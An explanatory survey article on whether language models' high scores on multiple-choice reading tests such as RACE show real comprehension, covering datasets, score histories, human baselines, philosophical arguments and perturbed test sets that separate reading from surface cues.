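# Do high scores on multiple-choice reading tests show that language models understand text? What perturbed test sets reveal

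## Multiple-choice reading tests and the scores language models get on them

A multiple-choice reading test gives the reader a passage, a question about it and a few possible answers, one of them correct. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and researchers use these tests to measure how well the models understand what they read. On RACE, the best-known of these tests, many models of 2026 answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. A high score is evidence of understanding only if the model reached it by reading the text rather than by using surface cues, which are features such as word overlap that predict the right answer without requiring understanding. To find out which the model did, researchers build perturbed test sets, which are copies of a test with every item altered in one controlled way, and see how the model's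 answers change.

An item is one question together with its passage and its options. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, give this example, shortened and reworded here:

- Passage: In an English village long ago, the person who received a letter had to pay the postage. Alice looked at the envelope of a letter, handed it back to the mailman and said she could not afford it. A gentleman paid for her. She told him that she no longer needed the letter, because Tom, her fiancé, had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work.
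- Question: Why did Alice hand the letter back?
- Options: (A) She did not know whose letter it was. (B) She had no money for the postage. (C) She did not want to open it. (D) She already knew what it said.

The right answer is D. The wrong options are called distractors, and B is a good one because it repeats the excuse Alice gives aloud. A reader has to connect that excuse with the explanation several sentences later.

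Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. Chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four options and 50% with two. If a model could answer a share *s* of the items without guessing and picked at random on the rest, its accuracy on a four-option test would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. A score of 44% would then mean that it could answer about a quarter of the items without guessing. The formula is a simplification, because real models can rule out an option or two and guess among the others, but it shows how much guessing can add to a middling score.

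### Why researchers took over the school format

The multiple-choice format dates back to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, according to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025). It later spread to schools, college admissions and language exams because machines could mark it. Language model researchers also like it because a computer can check the chosen option against the key, without anyone having to judge the answer. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) chose the format for their experiments in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* because people and models can take the same test.

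In 2017, the alternatives to multiple choice had clear drawbacks. Some tests required the model to copy its answer from the passage, which rules out questions such as "What is the best title?" or "What is the author's attitude?". In others, software blanked out a word and the model had to restore it. Automatic generation made those items noisy, and Lai and colleagues cite human scores of only 82% and 84% on two such tests. Balepur and colleagues think the field now relies far too much on multiple choice, and one of their reasons is that users seldom ask a chatbot to pick from a list. They still consider the format suitable for testing comprehension.

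### The main datasets

MCTest, an early multiple-choice reading test from 2013, has 500 short fictional stories that a seven-year-old could follow and 2,000 questions with four options each. It was too small to train the neural networks of the time.

RACE solved the size problem with 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions. Teachers had written the questions for English exams taken by Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues collected the exams from three public websites and removed duplicates, questions that relied on pictures and questions without exactly four options. The dataset has a middle-school part and a harder high-school part, and its test set has 4,934 questions. In a sample of 500 questions, crowdworkers (people paid per small task online) judged that 15.8% could be answered by matching words between question and passage, while 59.2% required some inference. Earlier work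 had put those shares at 39.8% and 20.5% for SQuAD, a popular test whose answers are copied from the passage.

Other datasets use different kinds of text. DREAM (2019) has 10,197 three-option questions about 6,444 dialogues, also from English exams for Chinese learners. MCScript (2018) has about 14,000 two-option questions on some 2,100 short texts about everyday activities, and some of the questions require common sense as well as the text. ReClor and LogiQA, both from 2020, use four-option questions to test logical reasoning about a short argument. ReClor's 6,138 questions come from graduate and law school admission tests such as the GMAT and LSAT, and LogiQA's 8,678 come from Chinese civil service exams.

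Belebele has 900 four-option items in each of 122 language variants, on passages from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts. The items are equivalent across languages, so readers can compare a model's score in Swahili directly with its score in English.

Several later experiments use a related task called natural language inference, in which the model gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence is "Alice handed the letter back unopened", then "Alice did not read the letter" follows from it, "Alice tore the envelope open" contradicts it, and "Alice was eighteen" does neither. A multiple-choice reading question can be turned into a similar task by joining the question and an option into a statement and asking whether the passage supports it. The best RACE model in the experiments of Sugawara and colleagues,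 which scored 86.8%, was first trained on sentence pairs of this kind.

### Two ways for a model to take the test

Until about 2020, most models tested were fine-tuned encoders from the family that began with Google's BERT. An encoder turns text into numbers and does not write answers. For a four-option question, it processes the passage and question four times, each time with a different option attached, and gives each option a score. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Before the test, researchers train the encoder further on the benchmark's own training questions (87,866 for RACE) so that the correct option scores highest.

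A large language model (LLM) generates text and usually takes the test without any such training. The prompt contains the passage, the question and all the options, and the model replies with a letter. A zero-shot prompt contains nothing else, while a five-shot prompt starts with five solved items. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at length. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese test of logical puzzles with several questions per text, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a median of about 22,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per text.

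An older way to score an LLM is to have it assign a probability to the wording of each option as a continuation of the text, without showing it the options side by side. The most probable option counts as its answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses this method and gives DeepSeek-V3 51.3% on the high-school part of RACE. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a later version of the same model 93.21% on RACE. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same two reports put the two versions less than a point apart (87.1% and 87.82%), so a large improvement in reading ability is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap on RACE. Most of that gap probably comes from how the two teams posed the questions and read off the answers.

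### Scores on RACE from 2017 to 2026

The first results were poor. A simple program that picks the option sharing the most words with a stretch of the passage got 32.2%, and the best neural network of 2017 got 44.1%. People found the high-school questions much harder, but the neural networks did about equally well on both school levels, which suggests that different things made questions hard for people and for these models.

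BERT and its successors raised scores within about two years. *ALBERT* (2019) lists 72.0% for the large version of BERT, 81.8% for XLNet, 83.2% for RoBERTa and 86.5% for ALBERT, or 89.4% for an ALBERT ensemble (several trained copies whose predictions are combined). Like people, these encoders did better on the middle-school part than on the high-school part. Later refinements brought small gains. *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering* (2024) describes an ALBERT that classifies each option separately as right or wrong, which lets it also learn from other kinds of question-answering data. It reached 90.7% alone and 91.4% as an ensemble.

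LLMs then reached the same level without separate training on the benchmark's training items. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports a five-shot score of 92.9% for Claude 3 Opus on the high-school part. The newest figures come from NVIDIA, which still reports RACE scores for its base models, meaning models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) together cover twelve base models from several companies, all of which score between 87.85% and 93.30% zero-shot.

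| Published | Reader | All of RACE (%) | High-school part (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Blind guessing | 24.9 | 25.0 | Lai and colleagues |
| 2017 | Gated-Attention Reader | 44.1 | 44.2 | Lai and colleagues |
| 2017 | Crowdworkers | 73.3 | 69.4 | Lai and colleagues |
| 2019 | BERT-large | 72.0 | 70.1 | *ALBERT* |
| 2019 | ALBERT, single model | 86.5 | 85.5 | *ALBERT* |
| 2019 | ALBERT, ensemble | 89.4 | 88.6 | *ALBERT* |
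| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | – | 92.9 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Mistral Large 3, base | – | 93.3 (see below) | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super, base | – | 91.4 (see below) | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

NVIDIA labels its figures simply "RACE", but ten of the twelve are exact multiples of 1/1,045 (for example, 963 correct answers out of 1,045 is 92.15%), and the other two look rounded. The high-school test set has 1,045 passages, so the software almost certainly asks one question per high-school passage. With so few items, a score near 92% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The best and worst of the five models in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* are only 14 items apart, so ranking the models by these scores would be rash.

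### What the human figures measure

Papers on RACE quote two figures for human accuracy, but only the lower one, 73.3%, comes from people taking the test. Lai and colleagues gave crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 100 passages with five questions each. Two workers answered each question and labeled the type of reasoning it required, for $0.70 or $1.00 per passage. The researchers doubted that every worker had read the long high-school passages carefully.

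The higher figure, 94.5%, is often called "human ceiling performance", but it is an estimate rather than a score anyone achieved. Lai and colleagues checked questions by hand and counted how many were unambiguous and had a correct answer. A perfect reader would get 94.5% if they missed every faulty question. A model could exceed that by choosing the listed answer to some faulty questions. For the high-school part, the ceiling is 94.2%, less than a percentage point above the best model's score in NVIDIA's tables.

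Models thus reached "human level" on RACE either in 2019, when XLNet beat the crowdworkers by more than eight points, or about now, depending on which human score is used. A careful human reader would presumably score somewhere between the two figures.

Human scores depend on how they are measured. Sugawara and colleagues had crowdworkers write 4,340 new four-option questions on passages from seven sources, including RACE. Their workers first had to answer at least four out of five ReClor questions correctly, and the human score was based on the majority vote of three people. It was 87.4% on all valid questions and 93.1% on those where two other workers had both agreed with the writer's answer. On questions that were not written to fool a model, the encoder DeBERTa scored 87.2%, compared with 89.0% for people.

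### Which tests developers still report

Leading developers have largely stopped using these tests. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, gathered 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official reports, and found that a company tends to drop a test once its models do well on it. They count a test as saturated once scores reach 80%, a level encoders passed on RACE in 2019. The 52 benchmarks don't include ReClor, LogiQA or RACE, but the list is incomplete, since Anthropic did report RACE for Claude 3.

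Researchers still use ReClor. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses it to study whether confidence estimates show when a model is wrong. The best recent evidence on the logical reasoning that ReClor and LogiQA were meant to test comes from similar benchmarks. In *HyperLogic*, three leading models of 2026 score within three points of each other on five of seven older logic tests, and on three of those they score 97% or more.

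Belebele is in wider use, mainly for languages other than English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) uses it to study when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. In *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a Polish model, mid-sized models average between 82% and 86% over 28 European language variants. Scores are much lower in languages further from English. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scores 87.6% in English and averages 45.1% over 25 languages, most of them African. On the same questions in Wolof, it scores 29.6%, less than five points above chance.

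## When a right answer is evidence of understanding

Whether a right answer is evidence of understanding depends on what "understanding" means. People who argue about language models use the word for at least three things: giving the right answer for the right reason, building a picture of the situation in a text, and connecting language to the world outside it. Reading tests are much better for measuring some of these than others.

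### Three meanings of "understanding"

A model gives the right answer for the right reason if its answer depends on the parts of the passage that make that answer right. In the story about Alice's letter, those parts are the sentences about Tom's signs on the envelope. If someone rewrote the story so that Tom had put no signs there and Alice really had no money, the right answer would change from D ("She already knew what it said") to B ("She had no money for the postage"). A model that had chosen D because of the signs would then switch to B.

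In Walter Kintsch's influential theory, people represent a text at three levels: its words and grammar, the separate statements it makes, and a situation model, which is a coherent picture of what is going on. The picture includes where and when things happen, what causes them and what the characters want. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, illustrate the levels with a story from MCTest in which a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother sleeps and then walks to a forest. "Who climbed out?" requires little more than grammar. "Where did she wander after escaping?" requires connecting several statements, though a reader might also get it right by picking out the place named in the story. A reader has to imagine the scene to say what would have happened if the mother had been awake. Sugawara and colleagues thought most reading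 tests hardly measured whether readers form a situation model.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) tried to test understanding directly in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*. For them, understanding a story means knowing at least where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. If a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back in, a reader should know that Rover was outside, that rain falls on things that are outside, and that most dogs don't like being rained on. Exam writers don't ask about such things because human readers already know them.

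Dunietz and colleagues took two stories from RACE and wrote 201 questions of this kind, nearly all in pairs that asked for the same information in different words. XLNet, which scored about 82% on RACE itself, got 37% of them right, where chance was 15%. Two people without technical training averaged 96%. When a pair counted only if both answers were right, XLNet scored 20% and the people 93%. The trial was tiny and the model dates from 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current LLMs. But they show that a model could do well on RACE's questions without grasping basic facts about the stories.

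Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set a different standard. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers can intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intends. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because intentions usually concern things outside language.

"Climbing towards NLU" makes its case with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the line and replies in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But then the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and later begs for help fighting off a bear with only a few sticks. The octopus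 has never encountered coconuts, ropes or bears, so it has nothing useful to say.

This argument is narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from pictures or interaction, and they allow that a model trained on reading comprehension data might learn some aspects of meaning, since such data mark relations between pieces of text. Many current models learn from images and human feedback as well as from text. The bear example is also dated. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered a plea for help against a bear with "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas today's chatbots offer sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice doesn't prove understanding. They say similarly that if systems that had learned only from unpaired texts became accurate enough at translation, it might turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.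 That position is consistent, but if it is applied to every task, no test that uses only text can show understanding.

Language models still differ from people in some ways. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments with 21 LLMs in which people had originally listed properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less than people do, and larger models came no closer to the human pattern. Current benchmarks don't detect this difference.

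A reading test can therefore show whether a model answers for the right reason, if researchers also change the text and see how the answers change. It can provide evidence of a situation model if its questions cover enough of the situation. It can't show much about a connection to the world, because the passage, the question and the options are all text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding in limited domains, where they generalize and reason in several steps, but not with the kind that comes from having a body and experiences. In the rest of this section, "comprehension" means answering for the right reason with the help of a situation model.

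### The argument from scores

The case for taking a high score as proof of comprehension has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test taker can answer most of the items correctly only by comprehending the passages.
2. The model answers most of the items correctly.
3. Therefore, the model comprehends the passages.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and scores above 90% on RACE leave no doubt that models get most of the items right. The weak point is the claim that only comprehension leads to right answers. At least four other routes can do so, and one invented item is enough to illustrate them all:

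- Passage: a few paragraphs on the British postal reform of 1840, after which senders normally paid for letters by buying stamps.
- Question: Who normally paid for a letter after the reform?
- Options: (A) The mailman. (B) The receiver. (C) The person who got the letter. (D) The sender, who bought a stamp and stuck it on the envelope.

A model could choose D because it is by far the longest option. If test writers tend to make the right answer longer and more precise than the distractors, a model can learn to favor long options. This surface cue works only on tests whose writers have that habit.

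Background knowledge would also lead a model to D, since many books and websites describe how stamps moved the cost of a letter to the sender. This knowledge is true and useful outside the test, but a model that relied on it alone would still choose D if the passage described an imaginary country where receivers kept paying.

If the item was in the training data with its answer key, the model may have memorized it. It could then produce D without using any information about the mail, and memorizing the item would not help it answer a new question on the same passage. This is a real possibility for RACE, whose items came from public websites.

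Lastly, a model could infer the answer from the options. B and C mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer, and it would be odd for mailmen to pay for the letters they deliver. That leaves D. Better distractors would prevent this inference. Unlike a surface cue, it doesn't depend on having seen other items by the same writers, so a shrewd person could make it on their first test.

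The passage can also contain surface cues. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) give an example from SQuAD in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*. The question is what helps to determine whether a geological fault is normal or thrust. A sentence in the passage uses almost the same words and includes the answer, "the key bed", so a reader who doesn't know what a fault or a bed is can still find it.

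The boundary between a surface cue and knowledge isn't sharp. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa point out that people call a pattern a bias if it holds only within one dataset, common sense if it holds in everyday life, and factual knowledge if it holds in the world without exception. Human readers also rely on background knowledge. Understanding why Rover ran indoors, for example, requires knowing something about dogs and rain. Background knowledge becomes a problem for a reading test only when readers use it in place of the passage rather than to interpret it.

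A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that comprehension is the most likely explanation of a high score. This is more plausible, but it still requires an estimate of how many items a model could answer correctly without comprehension, and a score alone doesn't provide one. A model might also use comprehension for some items and other methods for the rest. If it could answer 70% of the items by understanding the text, and two thirds of the remainder in other ways, it would score 90%. Later sections describe experiments that try to separate comprehension from these other methods by withholding parts of an item or changing its facts.

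### Why training favors surface cues

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why a model would learn a surface cue when its training data also contain questions that demand more. They built pairs of questions from SQuAD, each with an easy version that a simple trick could solve and a hard version that required the model to recognize a paraphrase.

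In one pair, the question was when Luther graduated. The passage in the easy version contained a single date, so the model could answer by looking for a date. The hard version also mentioned the year Luther entered university, so the model had to recognize that "received his master's degree" means "graduated". There were 7,072 pairs of this type. In another 8,514 pairs, the shortcut was to find the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

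BERT learned the easy versions faster. It took 250 training steps to score 90% on the easy questions with a single matching name, place or date, and 350 steps on the hard ones. (The score measures how well the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the right one.) BERT also needed fewer units for the easy versions. When the researchers blocked most of its last layer, 96 units were enough to score 91% on the easy versions, compared with 384 on the hard ones.

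They then mixed easy and hard training questions. BiDAF, an older neural network, scored 69% on hard test questions after training only on hard questions, but 55% when 90% of its training questions were easy. This is probably because each step of training adjusts the model in the direction that reduces its average error fastest. If a trick is quick to learn and solves nine questions out of ten, most of the error soon disappears, and the remaining questions add too little to the average to make the model learn something harder. With only 10% easy questions, BiDAF still learned the trick first, but its performance on hard questions then began to catch up.

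This is good evidence about fine-tuned encoders. It applies less directly to LLMs, which have less opportunity to learn the quirks of one set of writers. But LLMs are trained on text that contains many exams, and they may well pick up habits that exam writers share.

### Why a score can mean less for a model than for a student

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability its users think it measures. Validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so the same test can be valid for one group of test takers and not for another. For example, a written math exam may measure math ability well in native speakers but largely measure language ability in recent immigrants.

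Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa apply the psychologist Samuel Messick's six aspects of construct validity to reading tests. These require, among other things, that the questions cover the whole ability, that test takers reach their answers by the intended mental steps, and that scores relate to other measures as expected. They consider the mental steps the most important aspect for reading tests, but an accuracy score alone doesn't show which steps a test taker used.

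Teachers can usually take the steps for granted. Dunietz and colleagues note that we know a lot about what people must do to succeed on a multiple-choice test, but we have no such assurance about software. A student hasn't studied tens of thousands of items from the same source and can't recite thousands of past papers. Human abilities also tend to occur together. Someone who can work out why Alice returned the letter can surely say whether Tom was in the room, so an exam needn't ask. XLNet's results on the two RACE stories show that a model can have some of these abilities without the others.

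Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites research in which coaching raised people's scores on IQ tests but made those scores worse at predicting how they would do on other tasks. Fodor expects the problem to be more severe for LLMs because developers can shape the whole system, from its design to its training data, around a benchmark. Fodor also warns that tasks that require intelligence from people, such as playing chess, may not require it from machines. But chess programs are excellent at chess even though they don't think as people do, and a model that was equally reliable at finding out what texts say would be very useful however it did so.

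We can check whether a score means something beyond its own test by seeing what else it predicts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on four multiple-choice tests of common sense and on eight other tasks that should draw on the same abilities, such as interpreting sarcasm or judging whether a sequence of events is physically possible. After accounting for model size and for scores on tests of other abilities, common-sense scores consistently helped to predict only a few of the tasks, notably one about false beliefs and one about physical events. Cleaned-up versions of the tests were no better predictors. Some of the tasks had very few items (one had 31), and the models were fairly old, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact pattern may not hold for today's best models. Even so, a multiple-choice score does not necessarily carry over to every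 task that sounds similar.

### The Potemkin argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the worry about validity in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their argument is about concepts, such as the haiku, rather than passages, but it applies to any exam designed for people.

They start from the set *X* of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The argument then runs as follows:

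1. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all their haiku wrong in the same way. Call the set of interpretations that people can have *F*ₕ.
2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal whether a person understands. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*.
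3. Models may have interpretations outside *F*ₕ. If so, a model could answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere.
4. So a keystone test for people is also a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues call a success of this kind "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme.

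The same reasoning applies to RACE. Its distractors are meant to catch the mistakes that learners of English make, such as taking Alice's excuse at face value. If a model makes other kinds of mistakes, the distractors may not catch them.

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge, produce and edit examples of it. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong. For judging examples, where guessing would be right half the time, they doubled the share so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing.

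| Task | Average potemkin rate | Range over the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples (doubled) | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 |

In another experiment, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini almost never did. In a broader procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time on average, which is reported as 0.62 because this rate is also doubled. Here o3-mini did no better than average, so its consistency in the simpler experiment did not carry over to this one.

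The study's most serious gap is its lack of human scores for comparison. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but the researchers support this only with examples of errors they think no one who had the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism. It also gives rates half as large as the study's for all three tasks (0.28, 0.20 and 0.20), although Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the rate for judging examples. Even so, its author doubts that people would make errors 20% to 30% of the time and accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalize poorly.

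A correct definition is also doubtful evidence of understanding, because students can recite definitions they don't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and simulated stricter tests, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. They found only a modest improvement. But they credited a model with understanding only if it then got ten more questions right, and even a test taker who is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

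The formal definition is even stricter, since a single wrong classification makes *f* different from *f*\*. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku doesn't understand haiku. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to this kind of all-or-nothing thinking in general, arguing that understanding comes in degrees and that failures on particular tasks don't show that a model lacks it altogether.

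These objections weaken the claim that the models of 2024 and early 2025 had only a facade of understanding, and the rates may be quite different for current models. They don't weaken the argument about validity. An exam works for people because of the kinds of mistakes people make. Whether it also works for a model depends on that model's mistakes, which researchers have to find by testing it on more than the exam.

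### The Chinese room and the lookup table

People who argue from test scores and their critics both treat behavior as evidence of understanding, distinct from understanding itself. One could instead say that understanding is just behaving as if one understood. Two famous thought experiments are arguments against this view.

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. Slips of paper come in with a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out other shapes as instructed, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle was thinking of programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories, so the room is in effect taking a reading test. The answers are all correct, yet the person inside understands none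 of the Chinese. Searle concluded that no program can understand just by manipulating symbols according to rules.

The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which holds that the person doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of person, rulebook and paper does. Searle responded that the person could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, becoming the whole system, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that the person's head would then contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. According to the robot reply, the room lacks a connection to the world, and a program with cameras and arms could understand. Searle thought a camera would only supply more symbols. He granted that symbol manipulation could produce perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently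 sensitive test.

Searle's Chinese room matters less for reading tests than it might seem. The room's answers depend on the story in the right way, because the rules would lead to different answers for a different story. To answer well about any story, the rules would presumably also have to keep track of who is where and who wants what, which is much of what a situation model does. If Searle is right, the room still lacks a grasp of what the symbols are about, which a reading test cannot measure.

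Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that poses a more relevant problem. Block argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers could in principle write down every one in which one side's contributions are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would always respond sensibly, yet in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the thinking happened when the programmers wrote the lines. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

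One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences per hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post from Harvard, defends behavioral tests by arguing that a machine that passes them by memorization cannot exist. Block's answer to the objection is that a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute a definition. Anyone who changes the definition to exclude machines that need such enormous resources has already conceded that a machine's inner workings matter.

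Another objection, which Block rejects, is that the argument would deny intelligence to any machine that people program. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas somebody put every answer into the lookup table. An LLM is not such a table, since it can respond to texts that nobody has written before, but it may work like one for items it has memorized.

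Block's reply is fair as a point about definitions, but the size of the table matters a great deal for evidence. For a fixed test, the table is tiny. The answer key to the RACE test set has fewer than 5,000 letters. Altering the items makes the table grow quickly. If an item has 20 places where a writer could choose among three wordings, it has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions, and the right answer may differ in some of them. A model that does well on versions it has never seen can't be relying on memorized answers alone, although a surface cue that survives the changes would still help it.

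## Kinds of perturbed test set and how results on them are scored

How much an altered item can reveal depends on what the alteration does to the right answer. This invented item allows every main kind of change:

- Passage: Lena reached the square at half past eight and bought breakfast straight away. The bakery had been open since eight, but the café, the kiosk and the market were closed until nine.
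- Question: Where did Lena buy her breakfast?
- Options: (A) At the café. (B) At the bakery. (C) At the kiosk. (D) At the market.

The right answer is B.

| Variant | Change to the item | What a comprehending reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving edit | The passage now ends "The café, the kiosk and the market did not open before nine, but the bakery had opened at eight." | Keep answering B |
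| Meaning-changing edit | "Bakery" and "café" trade places in the passage | Switch to A |
| Meaning-destroying edit | The words of the passage appear in random order | Fall to chance, 25% |
| Partial-input test | The passage is missing | Fall to chance, 25% |
| Altered wrong option | "At the kiosk" becomes "At the dentist's" | Keep answering B |
| Reordered options | The bakery and the market trade letters | Follow the bakery to D |

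The meaning-changing edit keeps exactly the same words in the passage. A model that only compared the words of the passage with those of the options would therefore give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong. After shuffling, nobody could tell which version the words came from, or whether the answer was A or B.

Chance is only a rough estimate of how a model should score on versions that should be unanswerable. For example, people buy breakfast in bakeries and cafés more often than in markets, so someone who guessed between the bakery and the café would have a 50% chance of being right without reading the passage. Human scores on the same altered test are a better baseline, if they exist.

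Papers use different names for these variants. In their survey of shortcuts, Ho and colleagues call them label-preserved and label-changed tests, where the label is the right answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) use two types of test adapted from software testing. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, and directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect. One directional expectation test adds "You are lame." to tweets about an airline, which should not make a program rate them as more positive. Google's commercial service failed 34.6% of tests of this kind.

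Invariance tests on reworded passages need no answer key, because they only compare a model's answers before and after the rewording. A model that always answers B would therefore pass all of these tests. A reading test also has to count correct answers, and it should include edits that change which answer is correct.

### Three expectations and how an encoder fared

Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020), in *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, set out three principles for a model that understands what it reads:

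- Monotonicity: making a wrong option even less likely to be right should not lower accuracy.
- Sanity: accuracy should be poor when the input is plainly insufficient, for example because the question is missing.
- Reading: a model should choose only an answer that the passage supports, so accuracy should be poor without the passage.

They treat monotonicity and sanity as axioms. They concede that the reading principle depends on the task, since one could also allow a model to fall back on background knowledge.

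The researchers tested RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned encoder, on RACE and two sets of school science questions, ARISTO and QASC. The science questions come without passages, so software retrieves a few sentences for each option to serve as its passage. To test monotonicity, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the text of the question, and replaced that option's passage with ten copies of the question. They could change the passage for one option alone because an encoder processes each option separately, with its own copy of the passage.

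| Version of the test | ARISTO (%) | RACE (%) | QASC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Passage removed | 63.8 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| Question removed | 55.3 | 62.8 | 34.3 |
| Options removed | 46.8 | – | 50.2 |
| One wrong option replaced with the question | 25.4 | 45.8 | 7.9 |

RoBERTa met none of the expectations. The monotonicity result is the most serious failure, because the right option and its passage were still there. On QASC, which has eight options, RoBERTa scored below the 12.5% expected from guessing. It evidently favored whatever repeated the words of the question.

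The other failures have explanations that count less against the models. On ARISTO, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 63.8% without the passage, but a person who knows the science doesn't need the passage either. Shah and colleagues think surface cues are a more likely explanation than knowledge of science, though this test can't distinguish the two. Removing the options from a science question leaves the sentences retrieved for each option, which still contain some information about the options. A person given a RACE item without its question could look for the option that agrees with the passage, which requires comprehension.

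Shah and colleagues then retrained the model to judge each option separately as right or wrong, and added training examples with blank or mismatched parts, all marked as wrong. Its accuracy on RACE barely changed (83.9%), but fell to 20.6% without the passage and 12.4% without the question. These drops are weaker evidence of reading than they seem, because the model had been trained on blank inputs. The 12.4% score is also well below chance, so the model was not choosing at random. It seems to have given a lower score to the option it would previously have chosen. Retraining also raised accuracy from 45.8% to 72.4% on tests where the question replaced a wrong option. This is better evidence of reading, because the training had not included that change.

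### Controls

A fall in accuracy is evidence about the model only if the altered items are sound. People should therefore take the altered test too, and a meaning-preserving edit should leave them about as accurate as before. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave their human readers the added option "unanswerable", which helps to distinguish a broken item from a reader's mistake. They used 50 items per altered set, which is enough to detect a badly broken set but not slight damage.

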